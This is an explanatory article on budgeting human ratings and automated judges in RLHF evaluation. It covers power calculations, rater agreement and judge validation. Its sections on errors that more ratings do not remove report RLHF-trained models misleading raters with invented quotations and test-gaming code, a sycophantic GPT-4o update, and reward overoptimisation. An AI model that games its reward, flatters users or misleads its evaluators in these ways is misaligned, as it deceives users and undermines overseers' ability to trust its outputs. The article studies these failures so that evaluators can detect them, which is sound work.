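# Budgeting human evaluation and automated judges in RLHF

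## RLHF, human evaluation and automated judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good, which include most advice, summarising, creative writing and conversation. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI produced InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

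A team training a model with RLHF has to check repeatedly whether the newest version is better than the one before. Human ratings, the usual standard, are slow and expensive. Automated judges, language models that grade or compare responses in place of a human, are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit during training. An evaluation budget sets how much of each kind of evaluation to buy, and at which points in training.

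### One run from start to finish

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and supervised training on these produced a starting model. To collect preference data, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so a single ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The preference data covered about 33,000 prompts.

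A reward model turns such comparisons into a score. It is a model trained on human preferences that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. Training fits the numbers so that the gap between two responses gives the chance that a person would choose A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal reward scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted the contractors' choices correctly 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often, 72.6% of the time.

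Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which is the usual name for the language model in training. At every step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs no new human labels. To stop the policy drifting too far, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that training raised the average of

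r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's.

The training software periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report training for up to 1,200 steps in about 120 hours, or roughly ten hours per 100 steps. When the run ends, the team picks a checkpoint and decides whether to release it. The cycle can then start again, with people comparing the new policy's responses to train a new reward model.

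The reward may now also come from a language model that grades each response against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early statement of the approach. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum over the K items on the list:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

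where s is the grade on criterion c and w its weight. In *Autorubric* (2026), for instance, each prompt came with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, and a Gemini model graded the responses. The experts' judgement enters through the criteria, and nobody has to read the thousands of responses that the policy writes during training.

A training judge is a model whose score serves as the training reward, which is also the role of a reward model. An evaluation judge is a separate model that only measures the result. *Autorubric* used one Gemini model for both jobs and then added GPT-5.4-mini as a check, but the check also used freshly generated responses, so it could not show how much of any difference came from changing the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a cleaner arrangement, in which a cheap model supplies the reward and three frontier models from different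 vendors, too costly to run during training, score the finished policies. This arrangement still does not rule out biases that all the judges share.

### Signals at a checkpoint

The table lists the signals a team can use at a checkpoint, cheapest first. The waiting times are rough orders of magnitude and depend on the size of the test.

| Signal | What it measures | Wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
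| Training reward | The score that training is pushing up | None | Nothing extra |
| Evaluation judge | A separate model's verdict on responses to fresh prompts | Minutes to hours | About a cent per comparison |
| Crowd raters | The preferences of paid raters following written instructions | Days to weeks | Dollars per comparison |
| Experts | Correctness, and faults that other raters miss | Days to weeks | Specialists' time |
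| Live users | What people choose when they bring their own tasks | Days to weeks | Exposure of users to an unproven model |

Researchers usually summarize paired comparisons as a win rate, the share in which the rater or judge prefers one model's response. A win rate of 50% means the two models are tied. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% (± 3 points) against GPT-3 of the same size.

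That figure came from held-out human evaluation, in which people rate responses to prompts absent from the training data and the team never uses those ratings as reward. Ouyang and colleagues drew their test prompts only from customers who had contributed nothing to training. They also changed the rating instructions for potentially harmful requests, putting helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what they really cared about. The final ratings therefore measured something slightly different from what the reward model had learned to predict.

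*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) made the early case for automated judges. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But a judge and a human rater with the same agreement rate can still make different kinds of errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and model-generated data as the reverse. Buying more ratings reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove bias. If a judge favours long answers, for example, that bias is as large after 50,000 calls as after 500, and the extra calls only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

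Human ratings take time to organise as well as to produce. According to Lambert, teams that buy preference data from vendors receive it in weekly batches and must book raters for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. An evaluation that draws on the same workforce will probably face the same delays.

Experts can write grading criteria in advance for a model to apply, which avoids paying them to judge every response. The policies trained in *Rubricon* (2026) answered 500 held-out health prompts three times each at every evaluated checkpoint, and a model graded the answers against criteria that physicians had written. The grading model was also the training judge, so its misreadings could affect both the training and evaluation scores. Experts can also test models without a checklist. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experienced model designers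 who spend long sessions with each candidate before launch to catch problems that formal tests miss.

Live users supply the most realistic evidence. In an A/B test, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their feedback and usage with everyone else's. Public voting sites also rely on users' judgments. Visitors to Chatbot Arena put one question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply, and the site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. However, people may like an answer that is bad for them, and thumbs-up counts will not show when this happens.

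All of these signals become less informative once a team trains on them. A reward model's score is partly true quality and partly error. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features that people do not value, so error inflates the average score more and more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They use the term overoptimisation for the point at which further training raises the score while true quality stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with some language-model judges. A rising training reward therefore shows that the optimiser works, but does not establish whether the answers have improved.

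### What the evaluation is for

A team may need to decide whether to continue a run, which checkpoint to keep, whether to release it, or whether to buy new preference data. A different kind of error is acceptable for each decision.

Deciding whether to continue or stop training leaves the most room for error. Checkpoints stay on disk, so a team that stops too early can resume, and a team that stops too late wastes some computing time. The team only needs to know whether recent checkpoints are getting better or worse. A judge that overrates every checkpoint by the same amount still shows this correctly, because the error cancels when the team subtracts one score from another. If the overrating grows during training, it does not cancel, and the team may continue the run long after the answers have begun to get worse.

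Choosing a checkpoint requires ranking the candidates. Confusing two checkpoints that people can barely tell apart does little harm, but passing over a clearly better one wastes part of the run. Ouyang and colleagues picked their supervised starting model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. They would have stopped after one pass through the data if they had used validation loss, the conventional measure, but more passes improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. The score was a fair guide at that stage because the policy had not yet been trained to raise it. It could no longer be trusted to choose among checkpoints after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it.

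Release decisions leave the least room for error because mistakes reach users. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say. It launched the update based on the users' reaction, began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch "the wrong call". The good average results had hidden one bad behaviour, so release tests have to look for particular failures as well as estimate a win rate. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs too, so the test partly repeated the training signal. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative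 warnings even when A/B results look good.

To decide whether to collect new preference data, a team needs to know whether the reward model still predicts human choices on the policy's current responses. A win rate doesn't show this, so the team needs human verdicts and reward-model scores on the same recent responses. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, typically spread over six weeks, so a needless order wastes a lot of money. But if the team orders too late, the policy trains against a reward model that no longer fits it. Buying data early and storing it doesn't work well, because the most useful comparisons are between responses from the current family of models.

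### The running example

The following sections use one imaginary RLHF run as an example. It lasts 3,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, for a total of 30. In a human comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Each human comparison costs $5. An automated judge makes the same comparison for $0.01 and picks the same response as the human 80% of the time.

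These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not vendor quotes, but they are close to published values. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at between about $1 and more than $10, and that of a label from a model at under a cent. Specialists such as physicians could cost far more than $5. The 80% agreement rate is similar to the result Zheng and colleagues obtained with GPT-4, but a real team would have to measure the rate for its own judge and prompts. It would also have to repeat the measurement during training, because a judge that agrees with people about responses at step 100 may not agree with them at step 3,000.

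At these prices, 500 comparisons at every checkpoint would cost $75,000 with human raters and $150 with the judge. Time is as much of a constraint as money. At the pace Liu and colleagues report, the whole run would take twelve and a half days. If a batch of human ratings took a week to come back, the policy would have trained for about 1,700 more steps by then.

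## Sizing and pricing a human evaluation

The size of a human evaluation depends mainly on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. If a team would release a new checkpoint only when people preferred it to the current model at least 55% of the time, the evaluation needs to be large enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% would cost about 25 times as much and would not affect the release.

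### How many comparisons to buy

Any sample can mislead by chance, so the team also has to choose how often it will accept a wrong answer. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when the two models are equal, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. A common choice is 80%, which means missing one such difference in five.

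The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true value. For a win rate near 50% and n independent comparisons, it is about 0.5/√n. A measured win rate is significant at the 5% level when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, and therefore

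n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with 90% power, which raises the constant from 1.96 to 2.63. The table shows both versions applied to the running example, at $5 a comparison.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Cost | Comparisons for 90% power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $980 | 263 | $1,315 |
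| 55% | 785 | $3,925 | 1,051 | $5,255 |
| 53% | 2,180 | $10,900 | 2,919 | $14,595 |
| 52% | 4,906 | $24,530 | 6,567 | $32,835 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the cost. A team that stops at 500 comparisons because it has $2,500 to spend will detect a true 55% win rate only about 61% of the time. If the result is not significant, the team has learned little about whether the models are equal. For example, a measured win rate of 51% from 500 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46.6% to 55.4%, so a true win rate of 55% remains possible. With 785 comparisons, the interval is 47.5% to 54.5%, which barely excludes 55%.

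Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes per pair on Chatbot Arena, and six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points, a difference that takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% power. Two checkpoints 100 steps apart probably differ less than most pairs of separately developed models.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the difference before committing the full budget. In his worked example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgements implies that the full evaluation needs about 731 judgements. But that result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 70%, so it is a poor basis for choosing a sample size. A pilot is more useful for finding faults in the instructions or detecting a difference so large that the team needs no further ratings.

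Comparing more than two models creates more chances for a false alarm, as does testing again at every checkpoint of a training run. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, gives a single statistical model for any number of systems scored on the same questions. When there are few models, the simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. A team comparing every pair of three finalist checkpoints would then need about 1,050 comparisons per pair instead of 785.

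### Ties, pairing and clusters

Raters often see no real difference between two responses, and letting them record a tie can make the evaluation cheaper. Suppose raters are indifferent in 20% of comparisons and prefer the new model in 55% of the rest. If they must choose a winner and pick at random when indifferent, the new model's overall win rate drops to 54%, which takes about 1,226 comparisons to detect. If they can record a tie and the team discards the ties, the team needs 785 decisive verdicts, or about 981 comparisons, which saves more than $1,200.

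Counting a tie as half a win gives the same precision as discarding it, but the win rate here becomes 54% instead of 55%. The team should therefore choose the scoring rule before setting the threshold. It should also publish the share of ties, since a 55% win rate among decisive verdicts matters less to users if most comparisons were ties.

Pairing reduces noise by giving both models the same prompts. A side-by-side comparison does this automatically, because a difficult prompt handicaps both responses. When raters score each response separately, the team has to do the pairing in the analysis, by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference over n prompts as

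[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance term is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same prompts. If their scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and with it the number of prompts needed. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Teams lose much of this advantage when they compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline and then compare the two win rates. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 50% one takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,140 in all, if the checkpoints are tested on different prompts. Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes 785 and measures nearly the same thing. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces the number of baseline comparisons needed, but the direct comparison still requires fewer.

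All these figures assume independent comparisons. Prompts written from one template are not independent, and neither are successive turns of one conversation. A model that does well on one member of such a cluster will probably do well on the others, so each additional member contributes less information. For clusters of m comparisons whose outcomes correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

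If 785 comparisons come from 157 templates with five variants each, and ρ is 0.2, they carry as much information as 436 independent comparisons. The team would need 1,413 such comparisons to restore the planned power.

Clustered standard errors add the correlations within each cluster to the ordinary variance. Miller found that this correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. Lee found almost no increase in the standard error on Chatbot Arena, where visitors rarely repeat a prompt.

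Uncorrected error bars seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. An error bar half its proper width makes a sample look four times as large as it is.

### More prompts or more raters per prompt

A team with money for 785 ratings can show 785 prompts to one rater each, or fewer prompts to several raters. The better choice depends on where the variation comes from. Let τ² be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the share of people who prefer the new model changes from one prompt to another. Let w be the variance between raters judging the same prompt. With N prompts and K raters for each, the variance of the win rate is

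(τ² + w/K) / N

More raters shrink only the second term, whereas more prompts shrink both.

Rater agreement gives a rough estimate of the two parts. If two people who judge the same pair agree with probability A, then w = (1 − A)/2, and for a win rate near 50% the two variances add up to 0.25. An agreement rate of 70%, close to that of InstructGPT's contractors, gives w = 0.15 and τ² = 0.10. The same $3,925 then buys the following:

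| Raters per prompt | Prompts | Standard error | Smallest win rate detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 1.8 points | 55.0% |
| 3 | 262 | 2.4 points | 56.7% |
| 5 | 157 | 2.9 points | 58.1% |

Even with an unlimited number of raters, an evaluation on 785 prompts would have a standard error of 1.1 points, because the result would still depend on which prompts were chosen. Using one rater on each of 2,355 prompts gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

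This assumes that prompts cost nothing. If a new prompt costs c and a rating costs r, the best number of raters per prompt is √[(c/r)·(w/τ²)]. If a specialist-written prompt costs $20 and a rating costs $5, the formula gives 2.4, so two or three raters per prompt would be sensible.

Simulations by Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) support the single-rater design for win rates. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they simulated evaluations from datasets of offensive and toxic text. When they counted the items on which one model beat the other, as a win rate does, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. They also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile, but that result applied to metrics that measure the distance between a model's score and the average human score, which an extra rating always makes a little more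 precise. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for binary comparisons, which holds under particular assumptions and with large enough budgets.

Several raters per prompt make sense when the team wants to know how opinion divides on each prompt. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to split opinion and fewer to those with a clear consensus. However, its models predicted the amount of disagreement only moderately well and often underestimated it on the most divisive items.

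The number of raters also matters, because each rater has habits that affect all of their comparisons. Suppose individual raters' long-run win rates for the new model have a standard deviation of five points. If ten people produce all 785 ratings, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.4 points, and the evaluation is only as precise as one with about 440 independent comparisons. Spreading the work over 40 people lowers the standard error to about 2.0 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found the same effect in simulation, where a significant result needed a larger budget and more raters once the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

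### What ratings cost and how often raters agree

Few prices have been published, and they cover different kinds of work. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses the running example's figures, but as an illustration rather than a record of what anyone paid. Lambert (2025) gives a range of about $1 to more than $10 per preference label, which is closer to a market price.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid raters to judge whether models' answers were correct. Raters had up to three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. Raters judging computer programs had up to ten minutes for each one and earned $1 to $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. Those judging reading answers used the full three minutes, so they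 earned $30 to $60 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of recruiting and training the raters.

Experts can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and notes that some labelling tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour, a ten-minute comparison would cost about $83, and 785 comparisons would cost more than $65,000.

Paying more does not guarantee that raters will agree. Agreement on paired comparisons of chat responses is usually between 70 and 80%, as in the InstructGPT and GPT-4 judge studies, and two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Agreement looks lower when raters score responses on a scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 annotators received half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer, and two of them scored each response from 1 to 5. The two gave the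 same score 52.2% of the time and scores one point apart 30.7% of the time. Two raters' verdicts on Wen and colleagues' programs correlated at only 0.63, even though every answer was objectively right or wrong.

Low agreement can come from raters who misread the prompt or rush, and better training or a longer time limit may help. It can also come from raters who want different things from an answer, and training them until they agree would hide a real division among users. Asking raters for a one-line reason on a sample of split verdicts is a cheap way to find out which cause is more common.

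### Errors that more ratings do not remove

Human raters also share biases, and a larger sample doesn't remove them, just as it doesn't remove a judge's. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, agreeable or long. Suppose extra length alone raises the win rate by three percentage points. A policy that has learned only to write longer answers will then win 53% of comparisons. An evaluation with 2,180 comparisons has an 80% chance of confirming this as an improvement, and a larger evaluation has a higher chance.

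RLHF can make the problem worse, because training exploits weaknesses in the judgment of the people who supplied the preference data, and the final raters have the same weaknesses. Held-out prompts do not help, because the raters' judgment has these weaknesses on new prompts too.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a reward model fitted to earlier ratings of such arguments, and another on one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how human raters checked programs. The researchers then asked 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and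 after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

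Actual correctness barely changed. The reading models had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the reading raters had three minutes to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time.

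Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and experiments behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They think the bugs made the RLHF setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback rewards a model for misleading people, but the 18-to-24-point rises in accepted errors are a poor forecast for an ordinary RLHF run. A team has to measure the effect on its own policy.

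*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering, which means deceiving with statements that are literally true. These results don't establish how many of the misleading statements a careful rater would have caught.

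### Paying for more reliable ratings

Tasks with known answers let a team measure how often its raters are fooled. The team collects wrong answers from the starting model and from the current checkpoint, mixes them unmarked into the rating queue, and counts how many of each the raters accept. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 48%, about the size Wen and colleagues reported for programs, takes around 110 wrong answers from each model. At $5 each, the check costs about $1,100. The check works for mathematics, coding and questions about a supplied text. Finding no rise on these tasks is weaker evidence about open-ended advice, which has no known answers.

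Giving raters more time or hiring raters with more expertise can improve the ratings, but both use up the budget quickly. The table shows what $3,925 buys, assuming that a rater gets four times as long for a $20 comparison as for a $5 one, and that a specialist paid $500 an hour takes ten minutes per comparison.

| Kind of rating | Price per comparison | Comparisons | Smallest win rate detectable with 80% power |
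|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $5 | 785 | 55% |
| Four times as long | $20 | 196 | 60% |
| Specialist | $83 | 47 | 70% |

Forty-seven specialist comparisons are too few to estimate a small change in win rate reliably, but they are much more useful for finding the kinds of mistakes ordinary raters miss. A team can therefore use ordinary raters to estimate the win rate and ask specialists to check a few dozen of the responses those raters preferred, concentrating on factual claims. If the specialists find that many of these responses are wrong, the team should distrust the win rate, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

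Giving raters tools costs less than hiring specialists, but raters can still miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues' programming raters could run the code and write their own tests, but still accepted many faulty programs because their tests were too simple. A fuller set of tests prepared in advance would have caught more; the benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem. Language models can also help by pointing out possible errors for the rater to check. The model call might cost only a cent, but the team also pays for the time the rater spends reading the criticism. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried such assistance on subtle, misleading errors, so a team should run the known-answer check with and without it before paying for it for a whole evaluation.

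## Checking an automated judge before relying on it

The judge in the running example picks the same response as a human 80% of the time. To decide whether to rely on it, we also need to know which responses the judge and the humans compared, how often two humans would have agreed about them, and whether the judge's mistakes favour one of the models.

### Measuring agreement

A team should validate a judge on responses from the models it will compare, because a judge that is accurate on an old model's answers may miss a new model's mistakes. People label a random sample of these responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should label each response, so that the team can measure how often humans agree. The judge then grades the same responses, using the prompt and settings planned for the real evaluation.

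Suppose each label is either "good" or "bad". The judge's sensitivity is the share of human-approved responses that it also accepts. Its specificity is the share of human-rejected responses that it also rejects. Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels has a J of 0, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses.

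Raw agreement can hide a poor judge when most responses are good. Here are three judges grading 1,000 responses, of which people rated 900 good and 100 bad:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw agreement | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 96% | 30% | 89.4% | 0.26 |
| Balanced | 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 0.70 |

The useless judge has the highest agreement and the best judge has the lowest. J is more informative because it gives the share of a real difference that the judge will register. If p is the true share of good responses, the judge accepts a share equal to

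J·p + (1 − specificity)

If a new checkpoint raises the share of good responses from 90% to 94%, the balanced judge's acceptance rate rises by 2.8 points, the lenient judge's rises by one point, and the first judge's doesn't change. This assumes each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both checkpoints.

The same calculation works for paired comparisons, with "people prefer the new model" in place of "good". If the running example's judge is right 80% of the time whichever model people prefer, its J is 0.6, and a true win rate of 55% shows up as 53%. Detecting that smaller difference takes 2,180 judge comparisons instead of 785, at a cost of $21.80. Errors that favor one model do much more harm. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 also has a J of 0.6 and agrees with people 80% of the time on evenly matched models. But it would give a 60% win rate to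 a new model that people consider no better than the old one. A team should therefore look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

Collecting 200 human comparisons with one label each would cost $1,000. If they are split evenly between the two models, the 95% confidence interval for a J of 0.6 is about ±0.11. If the items are single responses and only 20 of the 200 are bad, the interval widens to ±0.18, because specificity is estimated from only those 20. Labelling extra responses that the judge rejected usually yields more bad ones, but the team then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

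How often a judge can agree with human raters depends on how often the raters agree with each other. If two raters agree 70% of the time, and each independently picks the better response with the same probability, that probability is about 82%. A judge that always picked the better response would then match a single rater only about 82% of the time, so 80% agreement is close to the maximum.

A judge's agreement rate is comparable with a human's only if both are measured against the same kind of reference, such as a single rater or a majority vote. Individual raters here agree with each other 70% of the time. A judge exactly as accurate as one of these raters would match the majority verdict of three others about 76% of the time, because a majority is more accurate than an individual. Comparing that 76% with the 70% would make the judge look better than a human when it is only equally accurate.

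### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the comparison fair by measuring the judge and each human rater against the same group of other raters. The test has five steps:

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
2. The team leaves out one person. For each item, it computes the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person left out.
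3. It finds the proportion of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's proportion is significantly higher than the person's proportion minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
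5. The team repeats this for each person, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many people the judge beats. The judge passes if it beats at least half.

For example, suppose three crowd workers label 100 comparisons. With the first worker left out, the judge does at least as well on 85 comparisons and the worker does at least as well on 80. The allowance raises the judge's lead from five points to 15, or about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to beat this worker after the correction. Without the allowance, the lead would be less than one standard error and the judge would lose. At $5 a label, the test costs $1,500.

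A pass justifies using the judge instead of recruiting another rater of the same kind for the same task. It does not show that the judge is better than people. With expert raters and an allowance of 0.2, a judge could trail every expert by seven points on 100 items and still pass. Across the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, nearly every model passed when the allowance, ε, was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A team should therefore fix the value before seeing the results.

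At least one of the six models passed the test on nine of the ten datasets, given the right prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to an RLHF evaluation, in which experts compared chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, yet in the test GPT-4o beat none of the experts. MT-Bench had only 120 comparisons with about two raters each, which may have been too little data to show that GPT-4o was good enough. The models date from 2024, so current judges might do better.

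Weak raters make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues recommend publishing the raters' agreement and using more items and a smaller allowance when agreement is low. They also recommend testing each domain and each quality separately. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, human raters gave 89% of the consistency scores as 5 out of 5. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed the consistency test, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores. The accept-everything judge has the same problem, which is a good reason to report J or a similar measure beside the test result.

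A team that can afford only one specialist can use a variant of the test that treats the specialist's labels as the reference and compares how well the judge and ordinary raters match them. At $83 per comparison, 50 specialist labels would cost about $4,150.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a correct label for each item, which many items lack. Two careful people can disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and a single person may think either verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate and show that validating judges in the usual way can lead to choosing the wrong one for these tasks.

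When raters have to choose one option, their votes depend partly on how they choose between labels they consider equally reasonable. Suppose 20% of people think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 30% think "not toxic" is, and 50% think both are. The share of votes for "toxic" is 20% if everyone in the last group chooses "not toxic" and 70% if they all choose "toxic". A filter that blocks comments when at least half of raters call them toxic would block this one only in the second case, although nobody's opinion has changed. A judge that resolves doubtful cases differently from people will therefore look inaccurate even if it rates exactly the same labels as reasonable.

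Guerdan and colleagues write the votes on an item as

O = F·E·θ

Here θ describes which sets of labels people would endorse after careful thought, E describes the mistakes they make through inattention, and F describes how they pick one label when several seem reasonable. Forced-choice votes measure only O. To estimate θ better, the team can ask raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, or add an option such as "maybe" and tell them to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

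Validation should then measure how well the judge does the task the team will use it for. If the judge will filter responses, the team should measure how often it makes the same block-or-allow decision as the population of raters; if it will estimate a win rate, the team should measure how far its estimate is from the human win rate. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by conventional validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method. They tested only this task, on which people are especially likely to disagree, so the loss may be smaller for ordinary helpfulness comparisons. Their model of human rating also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve doubts in the same way.

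A team can ask raters to mark every verdict they consider defensible on comparisons from its own prompts. Even a small sample would show how often raters find more than one. If most raters mark only one verdict per comparison, ordinary forced choices are good enough.

### Choosing which items to label

Random sampling is the standard way to choose validation items, but a small random sample can be unrepresentative. Metric Match, which Unell and colleagues developed for validation with very few labels, uses other language models to find a more representative sample. The judge and several other models first score every item, and the method computes the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs over the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the team can label and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to the full-set correlation. People label only that subset, and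 the correlation between their scores and the judge's is the estimate of the judge's reliability.

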